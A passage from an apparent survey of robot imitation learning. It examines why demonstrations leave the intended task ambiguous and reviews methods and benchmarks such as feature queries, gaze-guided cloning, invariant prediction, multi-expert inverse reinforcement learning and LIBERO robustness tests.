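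Most of the benefit came from weighting the demonstrations unequally. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the reward fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When they used the unequal weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot that hasn't named a feature has no good basis for using those weights, because it has no information about what the person was attending to. The explanation therefore helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. There is weaker evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

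The participants' movements suggest one reason. After hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the cup as far away as possible. Others showed a safe working distance and came closer than they had without guidance. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants roughly doubled. Those who exaggerated the distance may have been choosing their demonstrations to teach the robot, which the reward model doesn't account for.

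An explanation that named the feature didn't make the work feel easier. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were similar in all three conditions (25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot). Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. But people who only watched the robot often misidentified its problem.

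### A feature that never varies

The variance test flags features that vary too much, so it can miss a feature that the setup held constant. Suppose the laptop always stood at the far end of the table, and every path passed it at about 60 cm. The observed variance would be close to zero, and the formula above would give odds of 512 to 1 that the person was attending to the distance. The robot would treat 60 cm as a deliberate choice and never ask about it. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as a cause of missing information, but their test cannot flag them.

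The mistake comes from comparing the demonstrations with reference distributions from a less restricted setting. If the simulated demonstrators had faced the same fixed laptop and the same paths, the variance would have been just as small for those who ignored the laptop. With v₁ equal to v₀, the formula gives even odds for any observed variance. The robot could then detect that the demonstrations provide no evidence about whether the laptop matters, and either ask the demonstrator or move the laptop and request another demonstration. To do this, it needs information about how much each feature could have varied.

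The cup-and-bowl example has the same structure. The gripper always closes 10 cm from the bowl, so this distance looks like one of the person's aims. The language model would probably remove the bowl from the list, since few people would think it necessary for picking up a cup. The robot would then reach the right answer without asking the person.

### Choosing between two movements

Asking for another demonstration relies on someone who has already had trouble showing the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore had the robot generate two movements and ask which one the person preferred. The robot uses the results of the variance test and the language-model filter to set its initial beliefs. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about attended features, discards what they showed about flagged ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights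 near zero. It then chooses the pair for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs usually differ in the flagged features.

In simulation, this approach beat a standard method that started from the unedited demonstrations by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions. But when a feature was wrongly flagged, the robot discarded a good estimate and performed worse until the answers provided a new one. In the invented example above, the robot would discard its estimate for height on odds of 1.1 to 1.

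Naming the flagged feature with every question could also do harm. When only one feature was flagged, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse. A person who looks only at distance from the laptop can tell the robot that further away is better, but not how much tilt to accept for the extra distance. The model limits the total size of the feature weights, so as the weight on distance from the laptop grew, the others shrank.

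Merker and colleagues also tested the choices with 12 people. The edited starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. As in the earlier study, the researchers told the system which features had been neglected, so neither study shows how well the variance test works on people's own demonstrations.

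Participants rated the physical demand of these choices at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had moved the arm by hand in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature, and one was unsure how much priority to give it over the others.

### Marking what matters during the demonstration

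The demonstrator can point out the relevant objects during the demonstration instead of answering questions afterwards. In CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, a person attaches small patterned cubes to important objects and describes the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the patterns, and a vision model finds the objects the person mentions.

Training has two stages. In the first, the program blacks out everything in each image except the marked and mentioned objects. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation must match the recorded positions of the markers. In the second stage, another network receives the full images, with the markers painted out, and learns to produce the same representation. The finished robot therefore needs no markers or speech.

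The original problem can return in the second stage. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every full image, the new network could learn to predict the cup's position from the bowl's. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk with "play data", extra images of rearranged scenes with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. In two of their three simulated tasks, they collected as much play data as demonstration data. Someone still has to move the bowl, but marking the cup makes variation less work because nobody has to demonstrate the task again in each new arrangement.

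In one of those tasks, the robot had to pick up a red block from the middle of the table, though the block had stood only on the left or right during training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The more important test gave people the same amount of teaching time with and without the extra inputs. Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on each method. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings, drew seven minutes' worth for each method, and tested the resulting policies in nine arrangements, with three training runs each. CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for plain behavioural cloning.

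Part of this gain may have come from more precise position data rather than from knowing which features were relevant. The cup always started in the same place, yet plain cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues say the marker readings helped the robot when it needed to be accurate. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, which may have helped them decide what to mark.

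Mistakes in marking have unequal effects. If the person mentions the bowl by accident, the bowl stays visible and the policy may learn to use it, as in ordinary cloning. If they forget to mention the coffee machine, the program blacks it out, and the policy has to learn where to put the cup without seeing the destination. Dai and colleagues acknowledge both errors as a limitation and suggest that the robot could remind people during the demonstration.

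*Masked IRL* needs only a demonstration and a short instruction such as "stay away". A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infers whether the person meant to avoid the table, the laptop or another person. The same instruction can therefore mean different things with different demonstrations. But if the path bends around two objects at once, the comparison alone can't show which one the person had in mind.

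### Using the demonstrator's gaze

People also reveal what they are attending to by where they look, which takes no extra effort once an eye tracker is running. GABRIL, a method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses gaze to train policies for Atari games and simulated driving. It turns gaze points into a map that is bright where the person looked. Each frame's map also includes points from shortly before and after it, because people remember what they have just seen and often look ahead to what they will need next. In the Atari version, a point two frames away has about half the strength (0.7²) of a current one.

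During training, the policy network produces a map of the image regions that activate it most. GABRIL adds the squared difference between this map and the gaze map to the ordinary cloning loss. The network can still respond to regions the demonstrator didn't look at, but this increases the loss. The network doesn't need gaze data after training.

The main test used the 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. GABRIL improved the average score over plain cloning by 27.1%, about twice the 12.8% of the best competing method that also added a gaze term to the training loss. The effect varied greatly between games:

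| Game | Plain cloning, nothing printed | Plain cloning, action printed | GABRIL, action printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 568 |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

Gaze recovered about 44% of the loss that the printed action caused in Qbert, but almost none in UpNDown. GABRIL also improved performance in the games without the printed action, by 13.0% on average, so part of its benefit is unrelated to that shortcut. In the CARLA driving simulator, with 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

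The argument for GABRIL assumes that nuisance features don't affect where people look. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that this isn't always true, because even experts get distracted. They told participants to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which someone was distracted or played poorly, which removed some of the cases where gaze would mislead. The printed action was also a favourable test, because players didn't need it and, if it was added only to the training images, couldn't have seen it.

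In ordinary tasks, people look at things that don't affect their actions. A driver may glance at the brake light on the dashboard, and someone reaching for a cup may look at an unusual bowl. People also respond to things they aren't looking at, such as a car at the edge of their vision or a siren. A gaze map would discourage the network from using the car and couldn't include the siren.

Even accurate gaze data shows only where in the image someone looked. If they look at a red cup, a gaze map doesn't show whether the colour matters. It also doesn't distinguish an object's current position from its movement over time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed to stop a policy from copying its previous action.

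### What asking costs and what people can't answer

Questions take time and can become annoying. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites a 2010 finding that constant questions made the interaction undesirable. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared a robot that asked a question every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that waited for permission. People may also ignore questions they consider bad, as Cakmak and Thomaz saw in earlier work.

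The number of questions grows quickly if a feature's importance depends on the situation. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), participants taught a robot how much its distance from a person and from a stove should matter in different contexts. They answered 100 questions for each of these two features, after 50 practice questions about a third feature. A single yes-or-no question per feature would have been far quicker, but it would not have captured how the feature's importance changes with context.

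Some features are difficult to put into words. Cakmak and Thomaz's robot solved part of this problem by demonstrating the feature it was asking about. For example, it asked about the angle of a bottle by holding the bottle at several angles, so it didn't have to describe rotation about an axis. Human learners do this too, and 59% of the feature queries in the first experiment came with a gesture or an action. But this only works if the robot can produce the feature. A number inside an image network may combine the cup's position with the lighting and the colour of the counter, and the robot couldn't make that clear to the teacher with a sentence or a gesture.

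Asking the demonstrator also can't reveal a nuisance feature that nobody has thought of. Merker and colleagues' method needs a list of candidates, and CIVIL depends on what the person thinks to mark or mention. Recording in many kitchens works better here because it can vary such features without anyone having to name them.

Finally, people's answers may be wrong or incomplete. One participant in the cereal experiment approved the robot's way of pouring but noted in the survey that it would work only with a full box. Another couldn't answer yes or no to a question about pouring height because the answer depended on the circumstances. In the coffee task, a person may truthfully say that the bowl doesn't matter but fail to mention the case where it stands between the gripper and the cup.

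Small error rates add up over a list of features. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that eight answers are all right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A robot should therefore treat an answer as strong evidence rather than a fixed rule, and check the important ones against behaviour. If the person says the bowl doesn't matter, one more demonstration with the bowl in a new place would test that answer.

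## Whether demonstrations can determine the intended task

Another demonstration can show that the bowl doesn't matter, but other features, such as the colour of the cup, may still be the same as in every earlier recording. The intended equivalence class (all the performances that the demonstrator would accept) is identifiable if the demonstrations and stated assumptions leave only one possibility. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a test for the related problem of learning a reward function. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and so to the same distribution of recordings, no method that uses only the recordings can tell them apart. The same is true of two tasks that lead to the same distribution of recordings.

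Demonstrations alone often don't determine the intended task. A feature may never vary across the examples, may vary only because the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to it, or may matter in some situations and not in others.

### Constant features

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) prove in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that a learner can keep an irrelevant feature in its description of the environment without any sign of the mistake in the training data. They study environments that share underlying states but look different, such as kitchens with different wallpaper where a robot washes dishes. A good description of these kitchens would record where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not the wallpaper.

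Under this definition, a description is valid if any two observations that share it have the same expected reward and, after any action, the same probabilities for the next description. Keeping the features that affect the reward, the features that affect those features, and so on is enough to make a description valid. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the description also needs their velocities, which affect later positions and angles.

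Suppose the description also includes a feature m that had the same value v in every training environment, such as the colour of a counter that was always white. Because m never changes in training, including it doesn't separate any observations that were grouped together before, so the longer description is just as valid there. In a new environment where the counter's colour varies at random, a white counter may be blue at the next step, whereas in training it always stayed white. What follows the same description therefore depends on the environment. This means the longer description is not valid for all environments, and no check on the training environments could have revealed this.

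The harm depends on how the policy uses the extra feature. Suppose the policy aims at c + w·(m − v), where c is the cup's position. In training, m − v is always zero, so every value of w fits the demonstrations and training never changes w. If w starts as a small random number, it keeps that value. A later change of δ in m then shifts the reach by w·δ.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that invariant causal prediction can identify the right features if everything is linear and the training environments include suitable interventions. In one test, they used three variables, the third of which had no effect on the future. Their method dropped the third variable, and the resulting predictor was unaffected when the test set that variable to unfamiliar values. Ordinary regression on all three variables gave the third some weight, so the regression's errors could grow without limit. The method could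 detect the irrelevant variable here because its value had changed during training.

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study policies that make a single decision at a time, such as choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. They rule out constant features by assuming that every environment covers the full range of the observable features, which excludes a kitchen where the bowl never moves. They also assume that relationships that are stable in the observed environments remain stable in new ones. Under these assumptions, invariance matters only if the learner can't observe something that affects the outcome.

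### Counting the tasks that fit

Suppose n yes-or-no features have the same value in every demonstration. For example, the cup is always red, the person always uses their right hand, and the bowl is always on the left. Each feature may or may not be a requirement, so up to 2ⁿ sets of requirements fit the demonstrations. With ten such features, the maximum is 1,024 sets, and with twenty it is more than a million.

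This count assumes that each feature matters separately. But a person might accept either a blue cup or a left-handed grasp and still object to both together. There are 2ⁿ combinations of values, and the demonstrations show that one of them is acceptable. Each of the others may be acceptable or not, which leaves 2^(2ⁿ − 1) possible tasks. That is 128 tasks instead of 8 with three features, and over two billion instead of 32 with five.

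The count also grows if the person can want either more or less of a feature. *Masked IRL* considers five features of how a robot carries a mug, such as its distance from a laptop. The person may want each feature to be high or low, or may not care about it. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the person cares about none of the features.

If the features do matter separately, n answers are enough, one for each feature. Even a single demonstration may be enough. If someone does the task as before in a kitchen where all n features have changed, none of the old values was required. If they do something different, at least one feature matters, but the robot still has to find out which.

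### Features the demonstrator neglected

A feature can also vary widely without showing whether it matters. For example, someone carrying coffee past a laptop may be concentrating on the cup and not on its distance from the laptop. More demonstrations, even in another kitchen, won't show whether that distance matters if the person is just as preoccupied there.

The robot therefore needs the person to attend to the feature or to say what matters. Merker and colleagues describe their robot's question as a causal intervention because the robot directs the person's attention to the feature by asking, instead of waiting for the person to attend to it unprompted.

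*Masked IRL* gives some idea of how much an instruction can add to demonstrations. A language model infers from an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then adds random noise to each of the others and penalises any resulting change in the reward. This method outperformed earlier ones by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The earlier methods also received instructions, so the gain came from using the instructions to decide what to ignore. The method still depends on the language model choosing the right numbers.

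### Features that matter only sometimes

A driver should usually not copy the cars in the next lane, since one may be slowing down to turn left and another may be running a red light. At a pedestrian crossing, however, a neighbouring car may be braking for someone the driver can't see. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, use this example to argue against any fixed division of features into essential and nuisance, because a safe policy has to respond to the next lane at crossings and usually ignore it elsewhere.

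In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney defines a contextual feature as one that is irrelevant in isolation but relevant in combination with others. Shadows can work this way when a robot has to tell a raised knob from a shallow hole. When the lamp is on the left, the knob is dark on its right side and the hole is dark on its left. When the lamp is on the right, the dark sides are reversed.

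If knobs and holes are equally common and the lamp is equally often on either side, knowing only which side of the object is dark gives 0 bits of information about whether it is a knob or a hole. Knowing the lamp's position as well gives 1 bit, which is enough to tell them apart. A method that tested one feature at a time would discard both features. D'urso and colleagues warn that training a network to ignore such visual details can remove information that the policy needs.

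Ghosal and colleagues tested the problem in MountainCar, the simulated task with an underpowered car in a valley. In de Haan and colleagues' original experiments, the previous action was a nuisance feature throughout. Ghosal and colleagues added noise to the car's velocity in part of the valley. In that part, the previous action helps show which way the car is heading, so the policy should use it there and ignore it elsewhere.

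| Method | Average score (nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning without the previous action | −170.4 |
| Plain cloning with the previous action | −194.0 |
| De Haan and colleagues' mask search, using policy execution | −188.3 |
| Method of Ghosal and colleagues | −139.5 |

The mask search keeps or drops a feature for the whole task, and it often dropped the previous action. The method in the last row starts with labels of which features matter in each example. A network learns from these labels to predict which features matter in new examples. The policy then trains on data in which the other features take random values. In this test, the method received correct labels for 10% of the data, so part of its advantage came from information that the mask search did not have.

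The approach helped less on real driving data from Waymo. People had marked which other road users were irrelevant to the car's path. When Ghosal and colleagues deleted those road users from the test scenes, their method reduced the average prediction error by about 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774.

Demonstrations can in principle resolve this kind of ambiguity, because enough varied driving at crossings would show when the next lane matters. More recordings won't help if none of them include crossings. But the demonstrations have to cover each feature in each context. If n features may or may not matter in each of k contexts, there are up to 2^(nk) possibilities. For ten features and three contexts, that is over a billion, compared with 1,024 for a single context.

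### Essential features and permitted changes

As van Fraassen saw, deciding which changes to permit, such as new wallpaper or a moved bowl, is the same as deciding which features are essential. An engineer who can't list the essential features therefore can't avoid the problem by listing the permitted changes instead. Van Fraassen's symmetry requirement, which Lopez-Paz quotes, is that "problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution".

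Let e(o) be the essential features of an observation o. The permitted changes are all those that leave e(o) unchanged. The requirement is that the right action stays the same under all of them, which is true exactly when the right action depends only on e(o).

The engineer can also start from the permitted changes and group together the situations that these changes turn into one another. The essential features are those that distinguish one group from another. If moving the bowl is permitted, its position can't be essential; otherwise, two counters that differ only in the bowl's position count as different problems. The features in e(o) can also depend on the situation. For example, e(o) can include the speed of the next lane only at crossings, in which case the permitted changes depend on the situation too.

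The requirement doesn't determine which choice is right. In physics, experiments can help. Lopez-Paz also quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who observed that a falling body's motion depends on its initial position and velocity but not on the lighting. A physicist can check this by changing the lighting and dropping another body. But moving the bowl won't show the robot whether to reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl, because that depends on what the person wants.

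People can also define a task more or less broadly. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robot imitation, distinguishes four levels. The last column applies them to putting a cup under a coffee machine.

| Level | Change from the demonstrated scene | What the robot should reproduce | Coffee task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | None that would make the recorded movement fail | The movement | Moves the same cup along the same path |
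| Object end state | The objects are in different places | The final state of the objects | Puts the same cup there by another path |
| Semantic task | Other objects of the same kind replace the originals | The task, with the new objects | Puts a different cup there |
| Affordance | Objects of another kind replace the originals | The purpose | Uses a jar that can hold coffee |

The benchmark sets the level according to how the new scene differs from the demonstrated one. This is a reasonable convention, but a recording of someone using a cup doesn't show whether they would accept a jar.

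### Demonstrators who mean to teach

The discussion so far has covered demonstrators who simply do the task. Those who want to teach may choose more revealing examples. To explain even numbers, a helpful teacher would offer 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2, although random draws with replacement would produce either sequence equally often. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to demonstrations.

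In their model, an observer watches a movement j and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each possible reward function R. The observer assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and chooses the movement j with probability

P(observer infers R from j)^α / Σ P(observer infers R from j′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the available movements j′. A larger α means that the teacher favours the most revealing movements more strongly.

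Suppose the coffee teacher can leave the bowl in its usual place or move it before reaching for the cup. The observer initially considers the cup rule and the bowl rule equally likely. After the demonstration, the observer gives the cup rule a probability of 50% if the bowl stayed in its usual place and 100% if the teacher moved it. A teacher with α = 1 therefore moves the bowl with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, and a teacher with α = 5 does so 97% of the time.

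Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other, the teaching group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, some paths made the destination clearer than others. The teaching group took these clearer paths an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the teaching group still took more swerving paths (an average of 0.83, compared with 0.26).

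The second experiment is closer to the problem of finding essential features. Squares in the grid could be orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. An efficient route that misses the orange squares doesn't show whether orange is dangerous or merely out of the way. People who were teaching stepped on more of the safe colours and revisited squares more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task). A standard reward-learning algorithm learned the true rewards better from the teachers' paths, even though it assumed they were just doing the task.

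Teaching can also mislead a learner that doesn't expect it. Behavioural cloning would copy the extra loops, and *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) notes that traditional methods treat such demonstrations as suboptimal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) therefore trains artificial teachers to choose demonstrations that distinguish one goal from the others, and trains learners to infer their own goals from their own movements, which makes them better at interpreting the teacher. The paper reports that this was critical for reducing ambiguity when there were few demonstrations.

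But a teacher can only remove an ambiguity they have thought of. Participants in the coloured-grid experiment knew that three colours were in question and had practised with all of them. Someone making coffee may never imagine that a robot would follow the bowl. They would then expect the observer to infer the cup rule with certainty in either arrangement, so under the formula they have no reason to move the bowl.

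### Several experts and environments

Another reply is that experts in different environments can reveal what they have in common. The strongest results concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Here the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows an expert's policy perfectly. For any function Φ of the state, adding

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

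to the reward changes the long-run total by the same amount for every policy with the same starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The discount factor γ sets how much the expert values later rewards. Since Φ can take any value in each state, one expert leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a condition under which a second expert removes this freedom. With S states, two experts leave 2S free numbers. Because both experts have the same reward function, the rewards reconstructed from their behaviour must agree, which gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1. The one remaining degree of freedom is to add the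 same constant to every reward, which never changes the best policy.

If the two environments respond to actions in the same way and the experts have the same discount factor, the rank is only S. Rolland and colleagues used two environments on a 100-square grid, with different amounts of random error in movement. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

The condition can never hold if part of the state changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state. For example, an expert who can't influence the wind behaves the same whether an east wind is worth 10 points or nothing, so no number of experts can reveal its value.

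This does not necessarily affect the robot's behaviour. In a windy version of the grid, further experts gave no more information about the reward after four had faced different wind patterns. The reward still could not be identified, but the learned reward produced the best policy under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward that fits the observed experts is good enough for a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. The undetermined part of the reward could still cause trouble if the robot can do things the experts could not. For example, if no demonstrator could move the bowl, the learned reward may include an arbitrary bonus for the bowl's position, which a robot with a second arm could pursue.

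Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. A laboratory might change an object's mass or friction, which takes less effort than recording many more demonstrations. Their method first goes through all the available environments in turn, then chooses the one that should provide the most information about poorly known parts of the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn an equally transferable reward. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. This result applies to the available environments, but in others an error may remain that further demonstrations can't remove.

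These results require environments that respond differently to the same actions, so changing only the wallpaper isn't enough. They also assume that the experts share one reward function and pursue it in a known way, which excludes two people who disagree about the laptop.

A list of relevant features can make the problem much easier. In an investment model with 400 states, the equations of Rolland and colleagues had a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), they could identify it exactly. But their theorem requires that no feature on the list be a weighted sum of the others. If the bowl always stands 10 cm from the cup, the cup's position and the position of the spot beside the bowl are always the same number, so the condition fails.

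### What each approach adds

None of the four approaches can identify every intended task from recordings alone, so each adds an assumption or another source of information. However, a robot doesn't need to know which task was intended if all the remaining possibilities require the same behaviour in the situations it will meet.

| Approach | What it assumes | Ambiguity it removes | Ambiguity it leaves |
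|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the training situations | Nuisance features vary independently of essential ones, and the demonstrator does the task correctly each time | Whether features matter that were previously constant or tied to the task | Features that still never vary, neglected features, and contexts missing from the recordings |
| Keep relationships that hold everywhere | There are enough suitably different environments, and stable relationships continue to hold in new ones | Which of several useful features has a stable relation to the action | Constant features, nuisances that look stable in every training environment, and features that matter only in some contexts |
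| Test features by intervention | Someone can change the feature separately, and a reward or an expert can judge the result | Whether a chosen feature matters in the situations tested | Features that nobody changes, untested contexts, and preferences that the reward or expert overlooks |
| Ask the demonstrator | The person knows what matters and can express it, and the robot can name or show the feature | Whether the person was indifferent or inattentive, and whether a named constant feature matters | Features that nobody thinks to mention, and exceptions that the person forgets |

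## How well learned policies hold up when features are changed

The owner of a coffee robot can test what it learned from the demonstrations by rearranging the counter and watching where the arm goes, though they may never know exactly which task it inferred.

### A test with two halves

The test needs both changes that preserve the task, such as moving the bowl, and changes that alter it, such as moving the cup. The table gives invented results for four policies that all reach the cup correctly in one standard arrangement. Starting from that arrangement, a tester moves only the bowl in 100 trials and only the cup in another 100.

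| Policy | Right reach after the bowl moves | Different reach after the cup moves | Right reach after the cup moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same reach | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches for the spot 10 cm right of the bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches halfway between the cup and that spot | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reaches for the cup | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first policy ignores everything, so it passes every test in the first half and fails every test in the second. Its average is 50%, but it would be 80% if the tester had moved the bowl 400 times instead of 100, so the two halves need separate scores. The second half also has to check where the arm goes, because the third policy changes its reach every time and always misses.

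### What new lighting and clutter did to two policies

D'urso and colleagues tested two policies that controlled simulated robot arms. One had learned from 50 demonstrations to pass a cube from one arm to another, and the other had learned from 200 to stack a green cube on a yellow one. They ran each policy 100 times in each of 22 altered conditions: four kinds of visual change at four levels each, plus six combinations. The policies lost about two thirds of their success when the surroundings changed.

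| Change | Success, passing a cube | Success, stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| Look of the table and background | 9% | 71% |
| Lighting and shadows | 44% | 57% |
| Extra objects nearby | 33% | 0% |
| Cloth under the cubes | 22% | 41% |
| Combinations | 39% | 3% |
| Worst of the 22 conditions | 4% | 0% |

A new background ruined the first policy's performance but harmed the second's only moderately, while extra objects made the second policy fail every time. In the cube-passing task, combined changes did less harm on average than single changes. A tester could not have predicted these patterns from a list of features, so each policy needs to be tested separately.

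### Action drift

Running 2,200 trials is practical in a simulator but not on a real arm. D'urso and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no trials. Action drift is the change in a policy's predicted action between two images of the same situation, one original and one with a nuisance feature changed. If aₜ is the prediction from the original image at moment t and a′ₜ is the prediction from the altered one, the drift over T moments is

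d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖N(a′ₜ) − N(aₜ)‖.

N rescales each part of the action by its usual range in the demonstrations, so a joint with large movements doesn't dominate. The double bars stand for the length of the difference. If altering the image changes the two parts of an action by 0.3 and 0.4 after rescaling, the drift at that moment is 0.5.

Conditions that caused more drift also caused more failures. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking. This is strong evidence that drift can identify the most harmful conditions for a given policy, at least in these two tasks.

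Drift is less reliable for judging a single action. D'urso and colleagues point out that a large drift may be a switch to another valid movement, and that a small one may build up into a failure later. Drift also covers only the first half of the test. The policy that always makes the same reach has zero drift. Testing the second half would require moving the cube and comparing the new prediction with the right action for the cube's new position.

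### Retraining on a few chosen examples

D'urso and colleagues also used drift to decide what to add to the training data. Each candidate example was a short stretch of a demonstration, redrawn with a nuisance changed and paired with the original actions. Choosing the examples with the most drift tends to select the same mistake many times. Their method instead looks for a small set R that maximises

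Σᵢ wᵢ · max A(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the examples j in R.

Here rᵢ describes how candidate i changes the policy's action, A measures the similarity of two such changes, and wᵢ can give more weight to candidates with more drift. If nine candidates push the arm to the left and one pushes it down, a set of two covers more if it includes one of each.

The next table compares this method with simpler choices. The last column gives results for conditions not used in selection or retraining, with different colours and shadow angles, and extra objects.

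| Examples added | Unaltered scenes | Average of 22 conditions | Worst of 22 | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing: none | 96% | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Passing: 20 at random | 80% | 56% | 7% | 11% |
| Passing: 20 with most drift | 90% | 74% | 20% | 32% |
| Passing: 20 with varied drift | 97% | 96% | 53% | 57% |
| Passing: 500 at random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Stacking: none | 90% | 32% | 0% | 4% |
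| Stacking: 30 at random | 87% | 60% | 10% | 42% |
| Stacking: 30 with most drift | 92% | 63% | 22% | 44% |
| Stacking: 30 with varied drift | 90% | 76% | 20% | 48% |
| Stacking: 500 at random | 88% | 89% | 75% | 57% |

For passing a cube, 20 well-chosen examples did almost as well on the 22 conditions as 500 random ones. The benefit carried over only partly to new conditions, where well-chosen examples beat random ones by just 6 points in stacking. The results average three training runs with different random starting weights, and D'urso and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

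The new conditions were also harder, since the original policies succeeded in only 2% and 4% of trials, so narrow retraining doesn't explain all of the drop between the 22 conditions and the new ones. Even so, 500 random examples gave the best results on new conditions in both tasks. Careful selection saves effort when data are hard to collect, but it can't cover a change that is missing from the candidates. Nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot.

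### Benchmarks that alter familiar tasks

Larger tests of this kind mostly use LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which Fang and colleagues removed the instruction. Its standard test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, and leading vision-language-action policies, which act on images and a written instruction, succeed more than 90% of the time. Three newer benchmarks alter the tasks:

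| Benchmark | Task-preserving changes | Task-altering changes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera, lighting, background, image noise, rewording, added objects | Target moved, arm starts in another pose |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects' appearance, rewording, surroundings | Objects swap places, different task in the same scene |
| LIBERO-CF | None | Different instruction in a familiar scene |

Moving the target counts as task-altering because the arm has to reach somewhere else, even though the instruction and the goal stay the same. The classification is imperfect. For example, LIBERO-PRO's appearance changes include changes in size, and a larger bottle may need a different grip.

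Fei, Wang and colleagues generated 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks for *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). π0, the large pretrained policy from the camera experiment, succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks but only 13.8% with altered cameras and 6.0% when the arm started in another pose. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 79.5% of tasks with reworded instructions, but further experiments showed that it largely ignored instructions. Its success at picking up objects hardly changed when it received no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero and the robot tended to carry out the old task. Of these changes to instructions, LIBERO-Plus itself includes only the rewording, so a policy that ignores instructions does well on that part.

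Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly:

| Policy | Original tasks | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2025 test) | 76.5% | 15.6% |
| π0 (2025 test) | 94.2% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2% | 87.8% |

*RoboSeed* (2026) reported the ABot-M0 result after testing the policy without any extra training on altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 reached 85.7%. ΔWAM itself succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 46.2% for the best policy in the original benchmark results. According to the paper, new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult.

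### Moved objects and new instructions

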